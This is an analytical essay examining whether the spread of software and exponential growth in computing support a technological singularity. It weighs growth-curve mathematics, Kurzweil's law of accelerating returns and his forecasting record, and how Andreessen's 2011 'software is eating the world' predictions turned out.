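# Do the spread of software and the growth of information technology support the case for a technological singularity?

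## What is the argument, and what would it have to show?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change becomes too fast for humans to follow or control. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay for the mathematician, recalled a conversation about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, proposed a mechanism. He argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

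One popular argument for a singularity starts from the observations that software is taking over the work of one industry after another and that information technologies, meaning those that store, transmit or transform information, improve exponentially. From these, people infer that progress everywhere will speed up without limit, or that machines will overtake human intelligence. But both observations describe the recent past, and the conclusion depends on several more claims, any of which could be false even if both observations are true.

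### Six steps and two routes

With the missing claims written in, the argument has six steps:

1. Software takes over the work of more and more industries.
2. Information technologies improve exponentially.
3. An industry that becomes digital inherits that pace.
4. The gains add up to explosive growth of the whole economy.
5. Cheap computing yields machine intelligence.
6. That intelligence improves itself.

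This argument is a reconstruction that combines claims from writers with different aims. The best-known slogan for step 1 comes from the venture investor Marc Andreessen. In *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011), he was answering people who feared a new bubble in internet companies, several of which his firm had funded, and he drew no conclusion about a singularity. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil comes much closer to endorsing the whole argument. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he connected exponential growth in computing to its effects on all industries, to accelerating economic growth, and to machines that reach human-level intelligence and then increase it.

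Steps 1 to 4 form the economic route, from digital industries to explosive growth. Steps 2, 5 and 6 form the machine-intelligence route, from cheap computing to AI that builds better AI. The two routes share only step 2, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially. The spread of software, which is half of the popular case, therefore does not directly support the machine-intelligence route. Computing could become cheap enough for thinking machines even if farms and hospitals still ran on paper. There is an indirect link, because software companies pay for a lot of computing research. The economic route includes no claim about thinking machines.

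The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge relied almost entirely on the second route. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, basing this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how the prediction could fail. At a 1992 workshop, a minority of participants suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might have left the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, Vinge thought, engineers might never automate the design of ever more complex chips, and hardware progress would level off, leaving very powerful computers but no runaway. So even on his account, decades of exponential hardware improvement did not guarantee machine intelligence, and continuing that improvement might require smarter machines.

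### What the word "singularity" covers

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and found that most discussion falls into three groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which prediction fails.

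Accelerating change is the claim that technology, and with it the economy and society, grows exponentially or faster. It is the sense of "singularity" that researchers can test most directly with historical data, by checking whether the growth rate of a price or output series is rising.

The claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is about a mechanism Good described, in which smarter systems produce still smarter ones. This could happen without much change in growth statistics beforehand. Sandberg thinks that long-run historical series can probably neither support nor refute the intelligence explosion or the prediction horizon. This is a problem for the popular argument, which uses such series as its evidence.

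Vinge's singularity, at least in the sense people most associate with him, is a loss of predictability. He called it a point where "our models must be discarded", because people cannot model what minds greater than theirs will do. Kurzweil accepts the description of the singularity as a rupture in history, but he believes that people can already make meaningful statements about life after it, and he makes many.

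A development could be a singularity in one of these senses but not in another. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, only faster, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential. Without it, he expected a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb. By his standard, the economic route could succeed at every step and produce decades of extraordinary growth without leading to a singularity.

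The economist William Nordhaus uses the narrower term "economic singularity" for a sharp and sustained acceleration of growth driven by computing, which he marks by growth above 20% a year. At 20% a year, an economy doubles in just under four years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. An economic argument for the singularity would naturally try to establish this kind of acceleration, which has the advantage that statisticians could tell whether it had happened.

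Two of the remaining entries on Sandberg's list mark its extremes. In one, the singularity is the inflexion point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down. In the other, progress in some field becomes infinite at a finite date. Few people, if any, find this plausible, and Kurzweil explicitly denies it. He holds that growth rates stay finite and only look infinite to unaided humans. The mathematics of infinite growth still matters because it shows how such growth differs from an ordinary exponential curve, which stays finite at every finite date.

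### Four growth curves

People often call any rapid growth "exponential", but following the literature on the singularity requires distinguishing at least four growth curves. In the versions below, x is the quantity that grows and t is time in arbitrary units. Every curve starts at x = 1 with the same proportional growth rate, so any later difference comes from the curve's shape alone.

- Exponential growth: dx/dt = x, which gives x = e^t. The quantity grows by the same percentage in every period.
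- Double exponential growth: x = exp(e^t − 1). The growth rate itself grows exponentially; here it equals e^t.
- Logistic growth: dx/dt = r(K − x)x, where K is a ceiling. The curve looks exponential at first and flattens as x nears K. Its solution here is x = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rKt)), and the table takes K = 100 and r = 1/99.
- Hyperbolic growth: dx/dt = x², which gives x = 1/(1 − t). The growth rate is proportional to the size already reached.

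| t | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no finite value |
| 2 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 595 | – |
| 3 | 17.3 | 20.1 | 194 million | – |
| 5 | 61.2 | 148 | about 10^64 | – |
| 10 | 99.6 | 22,026 | a number of 9,566 digits | – |

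The logistic and exponential columns differ by less than one per cent up to t = 1. Real measurements have larger errors than that, so a good exponential fit to past data cannot rule out a ceiling.

The hyperbolic column comes from solving dx/dt = x². Dividing by x² and integrating gives −1/x = t + c, and the starting value x(0) = 1 makes c equal to −1. The solution is therefore x = 1/(1 − t), which has a singularity in the mathematical sense at the finite time t = 1, where the denominator is zero.

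On the exponential curve every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many doublings take infinitely long. On the hyperbolic curve the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. The double exponential falls between the two. Its doublings also get shorter, but only slowly (the hundredth takes roughly a hundredth of a unit), so their total time, like the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no limit. The curve therefore stays finite at every date, although its values soon become enormous.

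Steady exponential growth alone is not a singularity. Suppose the computing power one dollar buys doubles every two years. It rises about a thousandfold in 20 years and about a millionfold in 40, but it never becomes infinite. No date stands out either, because the power doubles in every two-year period. Likewise, an economy growing at a steady 3% will never cross Nordhaus's 20% line. The argument also needs either a feedback that makes the growth rate itself rise, or a threshold at which a steadily growing quantity starts to have new effects.

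A reply to this is that humans' ability to keep up with change is more or less fixed, so steady exponential growth must outrun it some day. That may well be right, but the reply adds a threshold, the human limit, and assumes that people have to keep up with the quantity on the chart. Calculations per dollar could rise a millionfold without a millionfold rise in the number of new things a person has to understand.

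### Adding a feedback

Sandberg discusses a general equation that shows how much feedback is enough: dX/dt = gX^φ. X can stand for knowledge or technology, g is a constant, and φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge or technology helps produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, X keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls as X gets larger, as it would if discoveries became harder to find. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date.

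φ needs to exceed 1 only slightly to produce a singularity. Starting from X = 1 with g = 1, a φ of 2 gives the hyperbola in the table, with its singularity at t = 1. A φ of 1.1 delays the singularity to t = 10, and a φ of 1.01 to t = 100. According to Sandberg, the most solid finding in the field is that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. But this finding doesn't establish whether φ is above or below 1 for any real technology, and most of the dispute is about that question.

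Sandberg reviews a model by the roboticist Hans Moravec that connects this to computing. Moravec assumed that computer speed V rises exponentially with the stock of knowledge X, so that V = e^X. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a constant rate, X grows in a straight line and V = e^t, which is the steady improvement of Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip). If computers do the research instead, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so dX/dt = V. Then dV/dt = V × dX/dt = V², which is the hyperbolic equation again. Because the link between knowledge and speed is the same in both cases, data from the period in which humans do the research would show the same clean exponential whether or not computers later took over, and so could not be used to predict which will happen.

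The proponents disagree about the strength of the feedback. Moravec himself thought V = e^X far too optimistic, though several weaker versions also reached infinity in finite time. In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil objected to a rate of increase that depends on the amount of knowledge raised to a power greater than 1, which he found hard to justify in theory. He preferred the double exponential.

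The economic version of such a loop is older than computers. In a model by the economist Michael Kremer, more people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and income per head stays at subsistence. Population then grows in proportion to its own square, as in the hyperbolic equation. World population followed a hyperbolic curve quite well for a long time, and researchers who extended the curve found that it became infinite at a date in the twenty-first century. Since about 1970, population has no longer followed the curve. Francis Heylighen, a theorist of social evolution, interprets the break as a shift towards slower reproduction with more investment in each child. The feedback had run for centuries, but it weakened because one link in it changed, even though technology kept improving. Any digital successor to this loop, in which computers multiply instead of people, also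 has links that could weaken.

The argument has to show only that the feedback exists and that it runs long enough before some limit stops it. Physical limits rule out permanent hyperbolic growth. Even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light reaches a volume of space that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on resources must eventually drop below any exponential. Some economists discard all models that reach infinity, but Sandberg finds this too strict. Physicists keep theories of gravity that contain singularities, and treat the infinities as signs of where the theory stops applying. A growth model with φ above 1 could likewise be right for several decades before it stops applying, and those decades might be what people mean by a singularity.

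### Adding a threshold

A threshold can make progress seem sudden even when the underlying technology isn't accelerating. In Sandberg's simplest illustration, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below. The machines look uniformly stupid for most of that time. Then they cross the fairly narrow range of human ability and keep improving, which feels like a sudden jump to the people watching.

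The economist Robin Hanson built a model on the same pattern. While machine intelligence costs more than human labour, computers complement workers and raise demand for them. Once machine intelligence becomes cheap enough, machines replace workers, and producers can add machines as fast as they can build them. Annual growth in the model then rises at least tenfold and the economy doubles in months, although Hanson did not assume that technology advances faster when the economy grows faster. Part of the result comes from his assumption that computing improves faster than other technologies. More important for this question, growth accelerates this way only when a machine that can do a person's job becomes cheap enough. The explosive growth therefore depends on step 5 of the machine-intelligence route, and a version that relies on ordinary software needs some other source of acceleration.

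In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a model that combines a threshold with a feedback loop. The model starts when machines reach roughly human problem-solving ability. From then on, money buys machine researchers, who join the human computer scientists. The doubling time of computing power per dollar starts at four years and shrinks in proportion as this community grows. If each year's budget could buy, at starting prices, as many machine researchers as there are human ones, the model reaches infinity in between four and five years, by Sandberg's calculation. With a tenth of the budget it takes about eleven years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback soon outweighs the starting conditions.

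The speed depends on the assumption, which the equations do not justify, that doubling the number of researchers always halves the doubling time. This implies that researchers never get in each other's way, experiments never have to wait for a factory, and each improvement is no harder to find than the last. Sandberg noted that few models explained how an intelligence explosion could occur at all. He thought this was perhaps the hardest problem in the field, since solving it seems to require some understanding of what minds beyond the human range can do.

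## How does Kurzweil argue from exponential computing to a singularity?

Kurzweil treats the growth of computing as one case of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He claims that any evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the results of one stage to create the next and therefore speeds up exponentially. Such a law would give a reason to expect growth in computing to outlast any particular kind of chip, whereas without it his forecast only extrapolates from past prices.

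### Feedback and S-curves

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes two feedback loops. In the first, better methods help people create still better ones, as when engineers use today's computers to design the next generation. In the second, a process that becomes more cost-effective attracts more resources, so cheaper computing leads to more spending on computing. He expects the first loop to produce exponential growth and the second to make the rate of that growth rise exponentially too.

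Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. He calls each approach to a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, a "paradigm". Progress within a paradigm follows the S-shaped logistic curve described earlier, levelling off as the method exhausts its potential. Engineers then move to a new paradigm, and in his account the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential.

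Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The machines span five paradigms: electromechanical machines like those of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to become the next paradigm.

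The long series is good evidence that the growth is not peculiar to silicon. It is less clear why the growth is so smooth. Kurzweil (2006) compares technology to a gas, because physicists can predict how a gas behaves overall but not the path of any one molecule. Unlike gas molecules, however, chipmakers work to a plan. They adopted Moore's law as their road map and spent vast sums to keep to it, as the philosopher Nordmann (2008) pointed out in *Singular Simplicity*, so part of the regularity may come from the industry meeting its own targets.

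### The derivation

Kurzweil gives the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He makes two assumptions, with c₁ and c₂ as constants:

1. V = c₁W. Computing power is proportional to knowledge.
2. dW/dt = c₂V. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power.

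Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). Knowledge (W) and computing power (V) both grow exponentially at the same rate. This is the feedback equation of the previous section with φ = 1. If each further gain in V took more knowledge than the last, φ would fall below 1 and the percentage growth rate would decline.

The evidence for these two assumptions is thin. Nobody can check the first on its own, because nobody has an independent measure of W. The second fits the early history poorly, since the exponential was already under way in 1910, when calculators contributed almost nothing to the design of later ones. Kurzweil calls the first assumption conservative because innovations multiply each other's effects (a better circuit type and a better algorithm each raise V by some factor). He may be right, but then human engineers adding knowledge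 at a steady pace would produce the same exponential without help from computers, as in the human-only version of Moravec's model.

To get double exponential growth, Kurzweil adds N, the resources that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t). The rate at which knowledge grows is now proportional to N times V, so dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], where W₀ is a constant.

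The second exponential comes entirely from N, whose growth is an input to the model. Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy forever, so c₄ must eventually fall to the economy's growth rate. Assuming that the economy will also accelerate would be circular, because the economic route is supposed to prove that.

The model also fails to match the size of the increase in spending, even if the data follow a double exponential. In the model, the growth rate of W is c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. When the doubling time falls from three years to one, the growth rate triples, so spending should have tripled too. But Kurzweil put the resources for computation at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005, which must be vastly more than three times what people spent on calculators in 1910. Either extra money buys far less progress than the equation implies, or something else shortened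 the doubling time.

The appendix also contains equations in which φ is above 1 and knowledge reaches infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil rejects these because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. He prefers dW/dt = W + W ln W, by analogy with networks. He reasons that a network's value to each of its n users grows with log n, so its total value is proportional to n log n. If W starts at 1, the solution is exp(e^t − 1), the double exponential in the earlier table. (The book prints exp(e^t), which doesn't quite solve the equation.) Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, valued a network at n² instead, and a W² term would have restored hyperbolic growth. So whether knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date depends on which network formula one borrows, and Kurzweil does not explain why knowledge should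 follow either.

Later data are a better test of Kurzweil's double exponential, which he fitted to twentieth-century machines as S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11), where S is calculations per second for $1,000. By this formula, computing power per dollar should have grown about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, with the doubling time shrinking from nearly 14 months to 11. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports growth of about 11,200-fold since the 2005 book, or a doubling roughly every 16 months. The comparison is rough because he constructed the two series somewhat differently, but the reported growth is only about one-twentieth of what the formula predicts.

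His newer figures show some acceleration. He also reports a 1.6-trillionfold gain since 1959, which implies a doubling about every 20 months up to 2005. But the average pace since 2005 is slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001, and for the formula to hold, doubling had to stay roughly yearly. The 2024 book's introduction describes the long-run graph as roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is the shape of an ordinary exponential.

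### How other fields are supposed to join in

Kurzweil always meant the law to cover more than computers. In 2001 he applied it to communications, memory, DNA sequencing, brain scanning and the shrinking of machines, and he expected the singularity to come from many such revolutions interacting. In 2006 he counted "our understanding of biology" as information technology and added that information technology "ultimately will underlie everything of importance". On this view, once researchers can record a subject as data and model it on computers, their work improves at the pace of computing. In his 2024 book he repeats the claim for medicine, citing the fall of about 99.997% in the cost of sequencing a human genome, and expects a digital revolution in biotechnology to cure diseases.

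This is step 3 of the argument. It becomes circular if a field counts as information technology only once it starts improving exponentially, because then no field can ever break the law. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accuses him of leaving out the many technologies that have broken it.

To his credit, Kurzweil sometimes names his measures in advance. In 2006 he offered figures for the cost of computing in 2010, the cost of sequencing a unit of DNA in 2012, and the resolution of brain scans in 2014. But these all concern tools for collecting or processing data, and none measures whether patients recover.

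Nordmann objected to this jump. He called it extrapolating an extrapolation, because people first extend Moore's law into the future and then apply it to another field. One of his examples was the "lab on a chip", which takes many more measurements from a single drop of blood than older methods could. Enthusiasts expected a second Moore's law to transform diagnosis. Nordmann answered that doctors already had more physiological information than they could use, and that more would help little without advances in pathology, physiology and systems biology.

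His other example was communication between brains and computers. People could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 by 2006, and forecasters extended this trend to the speed of speech by 2020. They overlooked the intense concentration that each bit required. To remove that limit, researchers would need to know much more about how particular thoughts correspond to processes in the brain, which they cannot learn just by building faster chips. The measured quantity can therefore grow exponentially while the result people want still depends on other advances.

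### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil predicts that AI will reach human level in 2029. His criterion is the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. He first published the date in 1999 and has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He predicts that the singularity will occur in 2045.

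The later date comes from comparing machines with human brains, not from a curve reaching infinity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil estimates that simulating the functions of one brain takes 10^16 calculations per second. He puts the human race at ten billion brains, which makes 10^26 in total. By his formula, $1,000 buys the equivalent of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. He puts yearly resources at a trillion dollars, a billion times $1,000, so one year's spending at that point would buy a billion times humanity's computing capacity. He concludes that machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence by a factor of billions before 2050.

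Kurzweil's singularity is a threshold he chose on a finite curve, set at 2045 because he thinks human life must be transformed by then. With spending held at a trillion dollars, the formula gives a multiple of about 24 million for that year, but the curve does not change in any special way there. Someone who thought a multiple of one thousand was significant enough would have picked an earlier date.

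He argues that even large errors in the estimate for the brain shift the dates by only a few years, and on his curve this is right. Simulating every neuron in detail would take about 10^19 calculations per second by his estimate, a thousand times his main figure for the brain, but that postpones the one-brain date by less than nine years. The dates are much more sensitive to the curve itself. Even if $1,000 had bought 10^16 calculations per second in 2023, with a doubling time that then stayed at 16 months, $1,000 would not buy computing equal to the whole human race's until around 2067, instead of 2049.

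Kurzweil has kept both dates. In the 2024 book, he says that progress is on schedule and describes the singularity as a metaphor for a change people cannot yet comprehend. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the cloud during the 2030s and to extend their minds "many millions-fold by 2045". *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes another statement in which he speaks of a billionfold increase by the same year. The 2045 date has changed less than either the multiple or the measured growth rate, so I doubt that anyone could derive it from the data alone.

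Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better. A 2018 survey found that AI experts expected it around 2060. Kurzweil reports that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus matched his date, and that it later moved as early as 2026. Many people dismissed his forecast in 1999, but it had become fairly ordinary. This is some evidence for his judgement about AI, but weaker evidence for his law of accelerating returns, because other people reached similar dates by watching language models improve.

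### Milestones

Computing prices are only part of Kurzweil's evidence for the law. He also claims that the overall rate of "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade, and infers that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. To support this, he plots major events from the first cells to the personal computer on logarithmic scales, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. The points fall close to a straight line.

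The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis built a well-known list of this kind. According to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined thirteen sources, one of them his own. His milestone dates are generally averages over clusters of events. The compiler of such a list has a lot of freedom in choosing events, and people remember the recent past more readily. If a compiler names about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before them, and continues this pattern back by factors of ten, the events will form roughly a straight line on Kurzweil's chart whatever the true pace of change.

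Modis drew the opposite conclusion from his list. He fitted a logistic curve to it and found that the rate of change had peaked around 1990. He later checked both trends against events in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. New milestones were due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 if the trend was exponential, and he saw none of them. If it was logistic, the next was due around 2033. Checking forecasts against events is fairer than fitting the past again, but the result depends on what counts as a milestone, and an admirer of Kurzweil could nominate the smartphone or deep learning.

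Nordmann reached a similar result with his own list. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen less change. He may well be right about what mattered most to people's lives, but one family's experience cannot settle whether technology as a whole has sped up. The disagreement mostly shows how easily people can get the curve they want by choosing which events to count.

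### Do new paradigms keep the curve going?

The more technical objection, made by Modis (2012) in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, is that all natural growth follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. By the time a logistic curve differs from the matching exponential by 15%, growth has reached about 13% of its ceiling, so a roughly sevenfold increase remains. Using data on US oil production, transistor counts and world population, Modis estimates that once a trend has begun to affect society seriously, it can rise at most fourteenfold. He applies this limit to every trend that might contribute to a singularity by mid-century.

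This looks wrong for computing per dollar. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that such trends were approaching the point where they would start to transform society, and he later put the growth since then at 11,200-fold. Modis was right that every exponential must end somewhere, but his rule for finding the ceiling was off by a factor of hundreds.

Kurzweil answers the S-curve objection with his law, under which a new paradigm replaces each exhausted one. Modis, who has studied such successions, argues that the small S-curves are part of a larger S-curve that also levels off, and that growth slows between one small curve and the next. He made the second point in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), and in 2012 he expected a lull of about twenty years in the improvement of microchips, lasting until around 2030.

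Kurzweil takes ever shorter intervals between paradigms as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's model, however, product generations lengthen until the larger curve reaches its midpoint and then shorten as it nears its ceiling. By this reasoning, a worker at a computer factory who notices product names changing three times as often as before could infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted. We therefore can't decide between these views from shorter cycles alone, and also need to know how much each cycle adds.

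Kurzweil's reply that some successor will turn up can't be tested in this loose form, because it has no deadline and a defender can describe any stall as the pause before the next paradigm. There are also only four past successions to generalise from, all in computing, and anyone who looks for a technology with a century of exponential growth will find one whose successors arrived.

Two stricter versions of Kurzweil's claim can be tested. The first is that growth continues through each change of paradigm without a long lull. So far, the figures for computing per dollar fit Kurzweil's view better than Modis's, although Modis's forecast concerned microchips and Kurzweil's measure also includes gains from other parts of computer design. The second is that the doubling time keeps shrinking, but by Kurzweil's own numbers it did not shrink as predicted. The evidence supports a succession of paradigms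 with roughly steady exponential growth, which is not enough by itself for a singularity.

More recently, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied successive S-curves to AI itself. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, they fitted the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023 with a sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research. The curves matched the data almost perfectly (an R² of 0.9996, against 0.9452 for an exponential). They estimate that the current wave grows fastest around 2024 and levels off between 2035 and 2040, unless a fundamental breakthrough starts a new wave. They conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

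I put little weight on that conclusion. Three logistic curves plus a starting level have ten adjustable numbers, so a close fit to a smooth cumulative series is not surprising. The data end just before the supposed midpoint, so they do not yet include the slowdown that the model predicts. When Jin and colleagues fit the systems from universities, companies and collaborations separately, the midpoints fall between 2017 and 2022, earlier than the midpoint for the total. These estimates conflict with the one for the total unless many recent systems fall outside those three groups.

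Their model also measures the number of systems and papers, which could level off while a few systems became far more capable. The new breakthrough they allow as an exception is the same as Kurzweil's new paradigm. Both sides expect a succession of S-curves but can't say when the next one will start.

### How his forecasts have turned out

In 1999 Kurzweil published forecasts for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The researcher Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that nine volunteers and a separate group from the website Youtopia graded 172 statements for 2009. For 2019, Armstrong sent out 105 statements in random order, as set out in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019*, and 34 people returned grades. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives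 the results.

| Forecasts for | Graders | True or weakly true | Could not decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The last row adds up to more than 100% because of rounding. Plain "false" made up 52% of the grades for 2019. Kurzweil graded himself much higher. In one count of his 2009 forecasts he marked 102 out of 108 correct, and in another, 127 out of 147.

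Part of that gap comes from how people divide and interpret the statements. One grader marked as false the forecast that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but marked as true the next statement, that local roads would still be mostly conventional, which was almost certain to be right. Forecasts that all depend on faster chips can also succeed or fail together, so they are not really separate tests. Armstrong thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance for forecasts this specific. I think he is probably right, but nobody has worked out what accuracy to expect by chance.

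The published percentages do not separate forecasts about computing from forecasts about its use, so the two can only be compared through individual cases. On hardware, Kurzweil expected an affordable machine in 2019 to perform 20 million billion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compares this with a computer that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion, and puts the shortfall at about a thousandfold. The comparison is harsh, because Kurzweil's 2001 model counts the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he considered at least a hundred times cheaper. Allowing for that factor reduces the shortfall to about tenfold. If computing power doubles every 16 months, the forecast was between four and thirteen years too early.

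He did worse when he named a specific technology. He expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019, but a reader commenting under *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 noted that they were not even on the horizon and that silicon still dominated. The reader thought the software forecasts had held up better, since speech recognition, automatic transcription and machine translation in conversation had all become usable shortly before the deadline.

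Some of Kurzweil's clearest failures are forecasts about daily life. He predicted that by 2019 phone calls would carry three-dimensional images so convincing that a person might not know whether the other party was in the room, and that equally convincing artificial touch would be widely available. Besides faster processors, this required comfortable displays and touch devices at prices people would pay, and a public that preferred them to an ordinary call.

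## How far has software spread through the economy?

Kurzweil's forecasts were least accurate when they depended on faster chips changing how people live and work. Step 1 of the argument, that software takes over the work of more and more industries, is a claim about this kind of change. Andreessen made the claim in 2011 with a ten-year deadline, so people can now check it.

### What Andreessen predicted

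Andreessen expected software to disrupt many more industries by 2021, usually through new companies from Silicon Valley. He thought this was possible because the necessary technology finally worked and companies could deliver it worldwide. More than two billion people had broadband, up from perhaps 50 million a decade earlier, and he thought at least five billion would own smartphones within ten years. Starting an online business had also become much cheaper. In 2000, customers of Loudcloud, a cloud-computing company run by his partner Ben Horowitz, paid about $150,000 a month to run a basic internet application. By 2011, the same application cost about $1,500 a month on Amazon's cloud.

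A hundredfold fall in eleven years means that the cost halved about every 20 months, close to the pace in Kurzweil's figures for computing up to 2005. But this estimate rests on only two prices, one of them from Andreessen's partner's own company. Both are also prices of an input. A bookseller could run a website for a hundredth of the old cost, but this did not make books cheaper to print or post.

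In some of his examples, the product had turned into data. The bookshop chain Borders handed its online business to Amazon in 2001 because it thought online sales unimportant. Ten years later Borders was close to bankruptcy and Amazon was promoting electronic books over paper ones. Netflix had ruined the video-rental chain Blockbuster, and the digital share of music revenue had risen from 2% in 2004 to 29% in 2010. In his other examples, the product stayed physical but software ran more of the work. Software controlled car engines and safety features, oil companies used supercomputers to look for new fields, and farmers combined satellite analysis of soil with programs that chose the seed for each acre. He wrote that health care and education were next.

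In oil and gas and other industries with a large physical side, he thought software would mainly help established companies rather than start-ups. He was also answering fears of a bubble, so he pointed out that Apple's shares cost only about 15 times its yearly earnings, roughly the market average, despite its profits and dominance. But a company can capture a market without making that market's product improve any faster. So even if all his forecasts had come true, they would have established step 1 without showing anything about the pace of progress.

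### How the forecasts turned out

They did best in media and retail, although the old companies survived more often than Andreessen's essay implied. In *Death of Software. Nah*, Steven Sinofsky (2026), a former Microsoft executive who writes for Andreessen's firm, recalls a conference audience that assumed Walmart was finished once Amazon had arrived. Both companies are now worth on the order of a trillion dollars, and Walmart sells online, in shops and in combinations of the two. Netflix went from mailing DVDs to making its own series, and the television company HBO started streaming as well.

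The record is much weaker for industries that deliver physical services. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (2023), went through a list of successful internet start-ups founded since 2009 and looked at which established industries they had changed:

- Social and messaging companies such as Instagram and Slack entered fields that other technology companies already dominated.
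- In finance, Square and Stripe put a modern interface on ordinary services. The cryptocurrency companies that hoped to make banks irrelevant were still far from mainstream use.
- In commercial property, WeWork failed to change the industry.
- In local transport, shares in the scooter company Bird lost 97% of their value in less than two years. Uber lasted, but Lee considered ride-hailing only slightly better than conventional taxis.
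- In lodging, Airbnb became a durable business with a modest share of the market.

Andreessen's 2011 prediction missed most clearly in health care and education. Lee found that hospitals used computers more for records and billing, and that some people learned languages from an app, but that people mostly went to the same schools and hospitals as 10 or 20 years earlier. In a newsletter later reported by Fortune (2023), Andreessen listed education, health care and housing among the sectors where technological innovation is "virtually forbidden", and he blamed regulation. That may well be the right explanation, but in 2011 he already knew that health care and education had long resisted entrepreneurs, and he expected software to overcome that resistance.

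Lee concluded that software transformed businesses that deal in information but left most of the economy's structure intact, because technologists underestimate how complex the physical world is. Three years later, the economist Brad DeLong recommended the article and compared software with steam and textile machinery, which in his words took a large slice of the world but still only a slice.

The first objection to Lee is that he looked only at companies founded since 2009, so he could find new giants but not old companies that had changed how they work. Andreessen had said that old companies would gain most in physical industries, but a carmaker or an oil company that now depends on software for half its work would not appear on Lee's list.

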